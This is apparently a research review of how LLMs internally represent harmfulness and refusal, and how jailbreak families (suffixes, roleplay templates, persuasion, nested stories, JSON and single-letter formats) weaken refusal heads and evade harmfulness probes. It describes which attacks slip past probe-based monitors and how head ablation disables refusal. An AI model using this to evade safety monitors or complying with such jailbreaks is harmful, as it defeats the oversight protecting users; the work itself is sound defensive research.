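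Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction may instead track dangerous vocabulary. Yeo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for separate harm and refusal features and found signs of both, which independently supports the separation. But according to Zhao and colleagues, these harm features often corresponded to dangerous trigger words in the prompt. A probe built on such features would be easy to evade by replacing those words. The XSTest result is some evidence that Zhao and colleagues' direction doesn't just track vocabulary, because prompts containing "kill" or "strangle" still came out as harmless. That evidence is weaker because the average for harmless prompts included similar ones.

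The harmfulness direction could also depend on the topic. Zhao and colleagues computed one for each of several risk categories in Qwen2. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for its refusal direction. They then ran the inversion task on harmful requests from this category, subtracting each category's harmfulness direction in turn. The model answered "No" to 100% of requests when they subtracted the category's own direction or the one for adult content, but to only 32% with the one for political campaigning. The average over all categories was 52%. The categories therefore share part of the harmfulness signal, but a probe trained on a few of them could miss others even when nobody is attacking it.

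Such directions may also track register, the style in which someone phrases a request. Standard sets of harmful prompts consist mostly of commands to write or explain something. An attacker could rephrase the command as a statement about how people do it, and a direction that partly tracks commands would then respond less, although the content is just as dangerous. A stronger objection is that harmfulness has no direction of its own, because models encode it non-linearly or use unrelated signals for violence, fraud and other harms.

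Phrasing can't fully explain Zhao and colleagues' results, because their harmless prompts were mostly instructions too, but it may explain part of them. They built a detector from the harmfulness belief, and on Qwen2 and Llama3 it did badly on a moderation dataset whose texts mostly aren't clear instructions. Adding 50 harmful examples from the category in question improved it greatly. The original training prompts may have covered too few phrasings or too few topics, but we can't tell which from this test.

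Another, simpler confound is that the activation at the last word of a request partly reflects the word itself. If the harmful prompts in a dataset tended to end in a noun and the harmless ones in a full stop, difference-in-means would pick up the endings along with any difference in harmfulness. Researchers could check for this with pairs of requests that differ in harmfulness but end in the same words.

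### Harmful and harmless requests with the same structure

The best evidence against the register explanation comes from *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of jailbreaks in different languages. The researchers took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and made a harmless version of each by replacing only the harmful phrases. Human reviewers checked that the sentence structure and length stayed the same. The researchers then translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in each language, using three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

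They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the 13 languages with the most training data, AUC was at least 0.85 from early layers onward. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to 0.5 in late layers. Phrasing can't explain these results, because both prompts in a pair have the same phrasing. A linear probe can evidently find something related to harm, but that could still be vocabulary, which differs between the two prompts.

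Ifebi and colleagues read the activations at the final post-instruction token, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, activations should mainly represent refusal. Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests in Swahili, one of the 13 languages. If the activation at that token reflected only whether the model was about to refuse, it would be nearly the same for harmful and harmless Swahili prompts, and no probe could separate them well. So the activation must also carry harm-related information, or traces of refusal too weak to affect the reply.

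The two results are compatible. The clustering test compares an activation with two averages, so it mostly detects the largest difference between them. A trained probe can use a smaller difference that the clustering test would miss. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say that harm and refusal could be interleaved. A probe at the final marker may detect harmfulness as well as refusal, and moving it to the last instruction token does not guarantee that it detects only harmfulness.

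Researchers can separate harm from refusal more cleanly by holding refusal constant at a single token. According to Zhao and colleagues, Han and colleagues (2025) did something close to this when they compared harmful and harmless requests that the model had accepted and found that the activations were separable in deeper layers. A signal that tracked only refusal couldn't produce that result unless the accepted harmful requests had also come closer to being refused than the harmless ones.

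### Do the results hold for newer models?

Llama2 dates from 2023, and Llama3 and Qwen2 from 2024. All three are small by current standards. Researchers have since found a similar separation in newer models, but how clear it is depends on the layer, the model and how they compute the directions.

In *HARC* (2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two tokens, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the directions peaked around layer 12 of 32 and was lowest in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. A probe that reads the last instruction token at layer 12 would therefore overlap with the refusal direction far more than one at layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most layers, with no such peak.

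Chua and colleagues then compared five model families, each at the layer where the directions seemed most distinct. Llama and Gemma showed the cleanest separation before the reply begins, while Mistral and Qwen were the most entangled. This seems inconsistent with the low cosines they report for Qwen elsewhere in the paper. Their results support the view that several families have two directions, but the amount of separation varies too much for a developer to assume a standard value for an untested model.

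Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The harmfulness direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction further along. It also separated harmful from harmless requests, with the two group averages 5.01 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify over 99% of requests correctly.

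But the same paper reports a cosine of 0.977 between the refusal and harm directions in GPT-OSS at the last instruction token. Reblitz-Richardson built those two directions from overlapping sets of prompts, which makes a high cosine almost inevitable. Within the model's written reasoning, where the directions are less entangled, the cosine was 0.49. The cosine depends heavily on the prompts and the token position, so it means little unless both are reported.

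Zhao and colleagues' argument depends mostly on the inversion task, which has had mixed results on newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. On Llama-3.1-8B it first appeared to flip 23%, but Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test using random directions of equal length as a control, because a large enough addition in any direction can disturb a one-word answer. In the repeat, the harmfulness direction flipped none of the answers and moved them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence from these newer models therefore comes only from Qwen.

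*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that routes each token through only some of its sub-networks, and compared the model's harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. The two were almost independent, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. Both came from the same layer in each comparison, so a mismatch between layers can't explain the low cosine. The change that accompanies refusal grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The harm signal was strongest at layer 9, but even there the group averages were only 0.95 standard deviations apart. On the same bell-curve assumption, a halfway threshold would classify about 68% of requests correctly, which is far too few for a useful probe.

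Even a result that holds across many released models may depend on chance differences in training, because each of those models comes from a single pretraining run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs and measured how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. Failure rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models fine-tuned from the same run, but at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. These figures measure behaviour, so they don't show that the harmfulness direction also varies. But if retraining on the same data changes which jailbreaks work, it may also change the separation between harmfulness and refusal.

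### Separate signals can still be connected

The refusal signal could depend on the harm signal even if the two have different directions. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, by copying parts of the activations between matched requests and measuring how far the refusal signal moved. Copying only the harm direction reproduced about a third of the effect of copying the full activations. Copying 16 directions associated with moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal, but 66% of the effect on the model's judgement of right and wrong.

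Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend partly on the harm signal, but not on much of the moral information that the model uses when asked for a judgement. The experiment used 42 pairs of requests, and the uncertainty interval for the difference between refusal and judgement includes zero. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test of harmful intent, so there was little refusal to explain. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on moral content about as broadly as judgement did.

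When refusal depends on the harm signal, an attack that suppresses the signal can make both refusal and a probe of that signal fail, even if the harm and refusal directions barely overlap.

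## Which jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal as well as refusal?

Knowing why safety training fails helps predict which jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal along with refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and researchers still sort jailbreaks by them.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

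Competing objectives arise when a prompt creates a conflict between the goals of a chat model's training, which are predicting text, following instructions and being safe. An attacker might tell the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, or forbid the words that refusals usually contain. The model obeys because the instruction looks harmless, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow. On GPT-4, the opening-phrase attack stopped working when Wei and colleagues changed the phrase to "Hello!", which a refusal can easily follow.

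Mismatched generalisation happens when a prompt falls outside what safety training covered but within what the model learned from its much larger pretraining data. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. It answered harmful requests encoded in Base64, probably because its safety training contained nothing like them. Asking for the answer in an unusual format, such as JSON, can have the same effect.

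Attacks built on these ideas got past refusal on all 32 requests that Wei and colleagues adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. But Wei and colleagues had only chat access to the models, so their account covers training and behaviour, not activations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two modes as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers don't understand well.

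The hypothesis implies that under competing objectives, the harmfulness signal should remain while the refusal signal drops, because safety can compete with another goal only if the model has detected something unsafe. Only a probe that reads harmfulness would then catch the prompt.

Jailbreaks that exploit mismatched generalisation may or may not weaken the harmfulness signal. A model may represent a request as harmful but never have learned to refuse in JSON, in which case the signal is intact. Or it may decode an obscure encoding well enough to answer without its activations representing the request as harmful, and then the probe fails along with refusal. If the model can't read the text at all, the signal will be missing, but the model won't give a harmful answer either. Missing such a prompt does no harm until someone builds a model that can read it. Wei and colleagues label these outcomes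 "unclear" and don't count them as successful attacks.

A probe trained only on plain English requests may miss a harmfulness signal that is present in the activations for other requests but takes a slightly different form.

### Potent jailbreaks lower a harmfulness score

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) made the early case that jailbreaks can suppress the harmfulness signal along with refusal. They tested 24 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts on Vicuna 13B, an open chat model from 2023. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words and structure. The average difference in layer 20 activations between the two versions gave them a harmfulness vector. They then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations for jailbroken prompts.

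Plain harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the harmfulness vector. The similarity was much lower for most of the potent jailbreaks, including those that forbid refusal words, assign the model an evil persona or bury the request among unrelated tasks. If the vector measures harmfulness, a probe that reads it would lose much of its signal on the prompts that get past refusal.

Four jailbreaks didn't fit the pattern. One asks for a titled encyclopedia article on the harmful topic, and another asks for the answer in JSON. Both could succeed while the cosine stayed high. The other two garble the request by dropping its vowels or swapping letters for similar-looking symbols. They pushed the cosine below zero but succeeded only 17% to 19% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that Vicuna may not have understood some of these prompts, in which case a missing signal does no damage.

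The encyclopedia attack is better evidence than the JSON attack that a jailbreak can work while the harmfulness signal stays high. It succeeded on 67.3% of requests to Vicuna 13B, against 26.1% for the JSON attack, according to a later version of the paper. The model refused many of the JSON prompts, and including them could be enough to make the average signal across all JSON prompts high.

The later version covers three more models. Effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness score in most of them, but Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how far a jailbreak lowered the score and how often it worked.

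Ball and colleagues also tested whether different types of jailbreak change the activations in the same way. They computed the average change each type causes, then subtracted it while the model processed jailbreaks that had succeeded before. On Vicuna 13B, this cut the average success rate from 100% to at most 13.1%, whichever type the change came from. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 66.2%. Subtracting a change computed from nonsensical suffixes also worked against readable jailbreaks, and changes computed from either of Wei and colleagues' two failure modes worked against jailbreaks from the other. So attacks from both modes have a shared effect on the activations at the point where Ball and colleagues read them. That effect could be a loss of the harmfulness signal or a loss of refusal, since restoring either one would make the model refuse again.

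### The score also measures refusal

Ball and colleagues say they read activations at the last instruction token. But they equate that token with the "end of instruction" tag, which in their Vicuna examples consists of the template markers that introduce the assistant's turn. These are post-instruction tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group mainly by refusal. Zhao and colleagues list Ball and colleagues' paper among those that read the final marker. Ball and colleagues subtract harmless from harmful activations there, and Arditi and colleagues obtained their refusal direction the same way, apart from the choice of prompts and layer.

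One of Ball and colleagues' own observations supports this reading. A jailbreak in their set asks for two replies, a normal one followed by an unrestricted one. The score rose as the model began the normal reply, which was a refusal, and fell when it started the harmful one. We would expect that fall if the score measured refusal rather than harmful content.

Refusal can't be the whole explanation, though. Another jailbreak includes worked examples of harmful requests with harmful answers, and the score spiked repeatedly inside that prompt, before the model had anything to refuse. The vector probably mixes harmfulness and refusal. Ball and colleagues recognise this problem in the later version, citing Arditi and colleagues, and repeat the analysis with a vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens. They still conclude that effective jailbreaks reduce the perception of harm in most models.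 Token position therefore explains part of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, but perhaps not all of it.

The same ambiguity affects *JailbreakScope*, a larger study by He, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, which tested seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. They trained probes on the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, then checked whether the probes rated jailbroken prompts as safe. In Llama2-7B, prompts that hid the request inside nested stories or coding tasks looked safe to the probes at every layer. Prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR, two methods that search automatically for effective wording, looked safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones.

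He and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks make the model misperceive harm, but two of their three types of probe may have detected whether the model was about to accept or refuse. When they worked out which next words each probe's direction promotes, the safe end of these two types promoted words such as "Sure" and the harmful end promoted words such as "cannot". They take this as confirmation that the probes found a concept of safety. It fits at least as well with probes that detect a coming acceptance or refusal, because such replies begin with these words. The third type, an ordinary linear probe, gave mostly uninterpretable words.

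Some jailbreaks make the model refuse in its first sentence and then answer anyway. In a study by He and colleagues, probes gave these prompts higher harmfulness scores than comparable prompts that the model answered at once, again as one would expect if the probes detect the coming refusal. This also means that even a probe that depends on refusal can catch some successful jailbreaks, because the model's activations at the end of the prompt already reflect the initial refusal.

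Their evidence from early layers is weaker. The probes rated most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, and He and colleagues treat this as a mechanism that the jailbreak methods share. But in Llama2-7B the probes approached 99% accuracy on ordinary prompts only from about the tenth layer, so some of the early "safe" ratings may be errors.

He et al. also report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between how safe the probes rated a jailbreak and how much it changed a few parts of the model that promote acceptance or refusal. They selected those parts by their effect on the words that the probe directions promote, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. They warn that accurate probes don't prove the model uses the separation between safe and harmful prompts when it refuses.

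### Suffixes mostly leave harmfulness readable

Before this work, Zou and colleagues (2023) tested in *Representation Engineering* whether Vicuna-13B complies with jailbreaks because it represents the requests as harmless. They extracted a harmfulness direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, and it classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then added either an instruction to begin the reply agreeably, which got past refusal about half the time, or an adversarial suffix, which nearly always did. Accuracy stayed above 90% with both jailbreaks.

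This result and that of Ball and colleagues, who used a version of the same model, could both be right even though they seem to conflict, because accuracy can stay high while the average score falls. Suppose that harmful requests score 0.55 on average and harmless ones 0.05, and that a suffix lowers both by 0.3, to 0.25 and −0.25. The gap is still 0.5, and a threshold of 0 would separate the averages. But a developer who had set the threshold at 0.3 using plain prompts would miss the typical harmful request.

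The comparison has other problems. Ball and colleagues tried the same suffix, but it isn't among the jailbreaks they list as effective on their newer Vicuna 13B. Zou and colleagues took their harmful instructions from AdvBench and their harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The two sets differ in style as well as harmfulness, so the direction may partly detect style, which a suffix wouldn't hide.

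Zhao and colleagues' comparison is more useful for a developer choosing which token position to read, because it scores harmfulness and refusal at separate tokens. They applied their two belief scores to three kinds of successful jailbreak. Suffixes and jailbreak templates generally made the refusal belief negative, while the harmfulness belief stayed high in some cases. With suffixes, the harmfulness belief was positive on at least 91% of successful jailbreaks in each of their three models. Whether templates removed the harmfulness signal depended on the model. The harmfulness belief was positive on all successful template jailbreaks in Llama2 and Llama3, but on only 53.5% in Qwen2.

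A positive score on a suffix prompt may not reflect the request. The suffix comes at the end of the user's message, so the last instruction token belongs to the suffix. A string of odd tokens might resemble the average harmful prompt slightly more than the average everyday task, regardless of the request. Harmless requests with the same suffixes would test this, but Zhao and colleagues compare the jailbreaks with refused harmful requests. Zou and colleagues' accuracy result is some evidence against this explanation, because a direction that responded only to the suffix couldn't separate harmful from harmless requests that both carried it.

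For roleplay, Chowdhury and colleagues did use matched harmless requests, and they found that a difference survived at the request's own tokens. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for templates in the two Llama models.

A jailbreak suffix may work without suppressing refusal. In Llama2-7B, He and colleagues identified one attention head that promotes refusal words and another that promotes acceptance. They scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its usual level on the prompts that activate it, which are harmful for the refusal head and harmless for the acceptance head.

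| Prompt (Llama2-7B) | Refusal head | Acceptance head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Adversarial suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested story (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Automatically mutated template (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The suffixes left the refusal head as active as before but raised the acceptance head's activity to nearly its full level. By contrast, the suffix that Arditi and colleagues analysed in Qwen 1.8B cut the output of the heads that contributed most to refusal. In one suffix prompt from He and colleagues, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the most likely next words, and "Sure" ranked higher in the last layers. A probe that measured only the refusal head's output would still flag such a prompt, while one that measured the balance between acceptance and refusal would probably miss it. The nested story is harder for either probe to catch, because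 it silenced the refusal head and activated the acceptance head.

These figures cover only one head of each kind in a model with hundreds of heads. They also don't support He and colleagues' broader claim that every jailbreak suppresses refusal components, since the suffixes barely affected the refusal head.

### Persuasion can remove both signals

Persuasion is the clearest case of a jailbreak that weakens the harmfulness signal. The attacker rewords the request, for example by giving it a respectable purpose. Zhao and colleagues found that some of these prompts had a negative harmfulness belief, meaning their activations were closer to those of harmless requests even at the last instruction token. The share with a positive belief was 41.6% in Llama2, 65.0% in Llama3 and 75.0% in Qwen2.

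Wei and colleagues' scheme doesn't predict this weakening of the harmfulness signal. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes claims of an educational or research purpose as competing objectives, and the 2025 taxonomy does the same for a harmful request disguised as an educational question. If the model had recognised the harm and merely given priority to being helpful, the harmfulness signal should have survived, but in many of these prompts it didn't. Apparently, a respectable purpose can change how the model represents the request, so that no conflict between objectives arises. A developer therefore can't tell from an attack's usual label whether a harmfulness probe will catch it.

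Another explanation is that persuasive rewording changes the request itself, and some versions may ask for something milder than the original. A low harmfulness score would then be partly correct, and labelling the prompt a successful jailbreak would be partly a mistake. Text classifiers also have trouble detecting these prompts. Llama Guard 3, a separate model from Meta, flagged at most 17.8% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken any of the three models. By the test we set out earlier, this suggests that many persuasive prompts are hard for any detector to catch, and that the protected model's activations aren't the only problem.

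### Restricting the form of the answer

Ball and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the JSON jailbreak. The model may recognise harm but not have learned to refuse in that format, or the instruction to use JSON may outweigh refusal. The harmfulness signal would survive in either case, so a probe's score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of models answering in a stricter format, multiple choice. It used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question both in its original form and as an open question without the options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused in open form. They answered the multiple-choice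 versions of those questions about as accurately as the other multiple-choice questions.

The instruction to reply with a single letter affects refusal more than the multiple-choice options do. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals but only 1.7% of its other answers. On questions that Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended, adding the letter instruction to the multiple-choice version cut this probability from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that it was answering a multiple-choice question had much less effect.

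The refusal direction showed the same drop. In Llama, at layer 11 and the marker right after the request, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction. Their multiple-choice versions had about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. A probe that reads refusal there would get almost no signal from the multiple-choice versions. Its signal on the open questions would also be weak, since plainly harmful reference prompts reached 0.34.

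To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, still far below the 0.5 seen without the letter instruction. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect, so competition plays some part in Llama. In Qwen, refusal didn't return at all, and the drop along the refusal direction was weak and noisy.

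Epifantsev and colleagues didn't measure harmfulness separately, so their result doesn't show that forcing the model to answer with a letter weakens the harmfulness signal. They relate the result to Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal, and argue that the format determines whether the same hazardous content triggers refusal. If so, a harmfulness probe should still score the multiple-choice version highly at the end of the question, before the options and the answer cue. Nobody has reported this test, which would be a good one because the dangerous content barely changes between the two versions.

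The table puts the families side by side. "Effect on harmfulness" refers to the request's own tokens unless the entry gives another position.

| Jailbreak family | Effect on refusal | Effect on harmfulness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | Suppressed, or outweighed by acceptance | Mostly survives | Moderate: Zou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues agree, but on small, older models |
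| Jailbreak templates and roleplay | Suppressed | Survives in Llama2 and Llama3, lost in about half of cases in Qwen2 | Moderate, and depends on the model |
| Persuasive rewording | Model complies | Often lost, in 25% to 58% of successful cases | Moderate: one study of three models, and rewording may soften the request |
| Nested stories and coding tasks | Strongly suppressed in Llama2 | Unclear: looks safe at the prompt's last token | Weak for harmfulness, because the probes seem to read refusal |
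| Encyclopedia article or JSON answer | Model sometimes complies | Stays high at the template's markers | Weak: exceptions within one study of one model |
| Forced single-letter answer | Almost eliminated | Not measured | Good for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, none for harmfulness |
| Garbled spelling | Rarely produces a harmful answer | Very low at the template's markers | Weak: the model may not have understood the text |

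## Why do some internal signals survive a jailbreak?

A jailbreak only has to change the reply, so it may leave much of what the model computes about the request unchanged. He and colleagues found that jailbreak suffixes left one refusal-promoting attention head in Llama2-7B fully active. Yin, Han and Li (2026) searched for such heads systematically in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, after noticing that the middle layers of two Llama models stayed active along the refusal direction even when an attack succeeded. They propose that attacks suppress some of the heads behind refusal and leave others active. If so, a probe could read the heads that stay active.

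### Tracing refusal back to individual heads

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its output at token i is

output = sum over tokens j of A_ij · W x_j

where x_j is the activation at token j, A_ij is the share of attention the head gives that token, and W is a fixed matrix. The shares depend on the prompt and add up to 1. They determine where the head reads, while W determines what it writes to the residual stream.

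Because W is fixed, researchers can work backwards from a direction r in a head's output to the direction in its input that produces it, using r·(Wx) = (Wᵀr)·x, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. Suppose W doubles the second entry of its input and writes the result into the first entry, and r = (1, 0). The input (5, 3) gives the output (6, 0), which extends 6 along r. Wᵀr is (0, 2), which depends only on the input's second entry when multiplied with the input, and that dot product is also 6.

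Yin and colleagues started from Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, at layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Llama-2-7B. They applied the rule to every head in that layer, added up the resulting input directions to get a refusal direction for the layer below, and repeated this down to layer 0. This gave each head its own refusal direction. They measured each head's activity by how far its output at the end of the instruction extended along that direction.

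The method is approximate because it ignores the small neural network in each layer, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The published procedure also traces an early head's output only through later heads, omitting the direct route in which that output stays in the residual stream until layer 12. The scores are therefore least certain for the earliest heads, and the explanation of successful attacks depends mostly on those heads.

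### Heads that attacks suppress, strengthen or leave alone

Yin and colleagues measured each head's activity on three sets of prompts: everyday tasks from Alpaca, plain harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside jailbreaks that worked. The jailbreaks included adversarial suffixes, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot prompts, which put a long run of example exchanges before the request. For each head, they smoothed the scores from each set into a curve and computed how much two curves overlap:

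overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they share no values. Yin and colleagues kept a head if its curves for harmless and plain harmful prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. They counted a kept head as stable if its curves for plain and attacked harmful prompts overlapped by more than 0.5. Otherwise they sorted it by whether the attack had lowered or raised its activity.

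| Type of head | Activity under attack | Llama-3-8B (416 heads examined) | Llama-2-7B (480 heads examined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Similar to plain harmful requests | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed | Lower | 21 | 20 |
| Strengthened | Higher | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones were mostly in layers 5 to 12. One suppressed head in Llama-2's first layer typically scored about 0.3 on plain harmful requests and −0.2 under attack, so by this measure it went from promoting refusal to opposing it.

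The counts depend heavily on the cut-off. In Llama-3, a cut-off of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed and 8 strengthened heads, and a cut-off of 0.6 gives 45 and 51. Yin and colleagues say their main conclusions hold across this range, but the figure of 21 heads is not a fixed property of the model.

The sample is also small. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3 in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken one. These are the right prompts for judging a backstop because they all got past refusal. But Yin and colleagues discarded the failed attacks, which would have been a useful comparison. If failed attacks lower the same heads just as much, then the wrapper lowers them whether or not the attack works, and the lowering doesn't explain why some attacks succeed.

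### What happens when researchers change the heads

Yin and colleagues imitated the attack by giving the models plain harmful requests and subtracting 0.8 times each suppressed head's refusal direction from that head's output. The attack success rate rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama-3 and 83.7% in Llama-2. Doing the same to equal numbers of random heads gave rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. Altering only eight of the suppressed heads was nearly as effective, with rates of 95.0% and 81.6%.

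So interfering with a few heads is enough to stop refusal, though Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks work only this way. Subtraction is also a stronger change than switching a head off, because it can push the head's output against refusal. When *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) set three safety-related heads in Llama-2-7B to zero, attack success on AdvBench rose only from 16.0% to 34.0%. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) got a much larger effect in the same model, from 4% to 64%, by disabling a single head chosen for the particular request. Real attacks seem to push the suppressed heads below their level on harmless prompts, so subtraction changes them in the same direction. But Yin and colleagues chose the factor of 0.8 because smaller values had little effect and larger ones made the replies unstable, so it may not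 match the size of the change in real attacks.

Larger models may be harder to disable this way. In Llama-3-70B, altering eight heads raised attack success only from 6% to about 7%, and reaching 97% took about 40 heads. That test used 50 requests, and Yin and colleagues had only 40 successful attack pairs for sorting the heads. Training may matter too. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also found that safety behaviour was often concentrated in a small subset of heads, and used training to spread it across more heads.

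Yin and colleagues made the same subtraction for the strengthened heads while the model processed successful attacks. They then averaged the absolute activity of all heads in the middle layers, from the refusal direction's layer to layer 25.

| Mean absolute activity in the middle layers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.0086 | 0.397 |
| Successful attacks | 0.0062 | 0.222 |
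| Successful attacks, strengthened heads suppressed | 0.0053 | 0.181 |

Suppressing the strengthened heads lowered the activity by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2. These heads therefore contribute to the surviving activity, but over four-fifths of it remained when they were suppressed. Yin and colleagues don't report a comparison with suppressing randomly chosen heads, so some of the drop might come from disturbing any heads at all.

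### How much actually survives

The first two rows of the table show that the signal weakens under attack. Activity was 28% lower than on plain harmful requests in Llama-3 and 44% lower in Llama-2. A probe whose threshold was set on plain requests could miss attacked ones because of this drop alone.

The true loss could be larger, because absolute values ignore sign. Suppose three heads each have an activity of +0.3, so the mean absolute activity is 0.3 and the total push towards refusal is 0.9. If an attack flips one head to −0.3, the total falls to 0.3, but the mean absolute activity stays at 0.3 because it still counts the flipped head as surviving activity, even though that head now opposes refusal.

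The table also has no row for harmless prompts, so we can't tell how much of the 0.222 in Llama-2 is related to harm. If harmless prompts gave 0.05, attacked prompts would keep about half of the original gap between harmful and harmless prompts. If they gave 0.20, attacked prompts would keep about a tenth of it, and a probe would have very little signal to detect.

### The surviving signal may come from the wrapper

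Yin and colleagues split each head's score by token to find out where the activity comes from. A head's output is a sum over tokens, so they could add up the contributions of the harmful request and the attack's wrapper separately. They measured these contributions in standard deviations of the head's activity on harmless prompts. The request's tokens contributed almost nothing to either type of head, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The wrapper's tokens contributed about −1.5 to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones.

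Yin and colleagues conclude that the wrapper suppresses certain heads without erasing the model's representation of harm. This is reasonable for the suppressed heads, but the same numbers are a problem for the strengthened heads, because the activity that is supposed to represent harm there comes almost entirely from the wrapper.

These heads passed the first filter because they separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an overlap below 0.5 means the averages were at least 1.35 standard deviations apart. Under attack, the request's own tokens typically contribute about a tenth of that separation or less. The strengthened heads may have largely stopped responding to the request and started responding to the wrapper.

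Some internal signals may survive partly because the model attends less to the request during a jailbreak. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention from the last input token to the harmful request, as a fraction of its value without a jailbreak. In Gemma2-9B, the median across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of a search for an adversarial suffix to about 0.3 at the end. They found the same pattern in three other models, and with AutoDAN and many-shot prompts. A head that attends less to the request passes on less of its content, even if the request's own activations clearly represent harm.

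The wrapper's contribution to the score could partly reflect the request itself, because by layers 5 to 12 earlier heads have already copied information between tokens. This is possible only for wrapper tokens that come after the request. In a many-shot prompt the wrapper comes first, so its tokens can't contain information about the request, but they can contain a real harm signal from the examples. Yin and colleagues pool their attacks, so their figures don't separate these cases. They also show one roleplay prompt in which the words naming the forbidden content raised the harm score in three models, but that score came from a detector that uses many more heads than just the strengthened ones.

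The missing control is a set of harmless requests in the same wrappers. Suppose a strengthened head scores 1.4 on plain harmful requests and 2.0 on attacked ones. If it scores 0.2 on harmless requests in the same wrappers, it still detects harm, but if it scores 1.9, it mostly detects the wrapper. In the second case, a probe that relied on this head would catch familiar jailbreaks but also flag people who use the same roleplay template for harmless stories, and it could miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar wrapper.

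Controls like this have changed how researchers interpreted probes before. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts, where accuracy was nearly perfect. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified at least 83% of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. That study didn't involve jailbreaks, but prompts that share a jailbreak wrapper have a much more conspicuous feature in common than phrasing.

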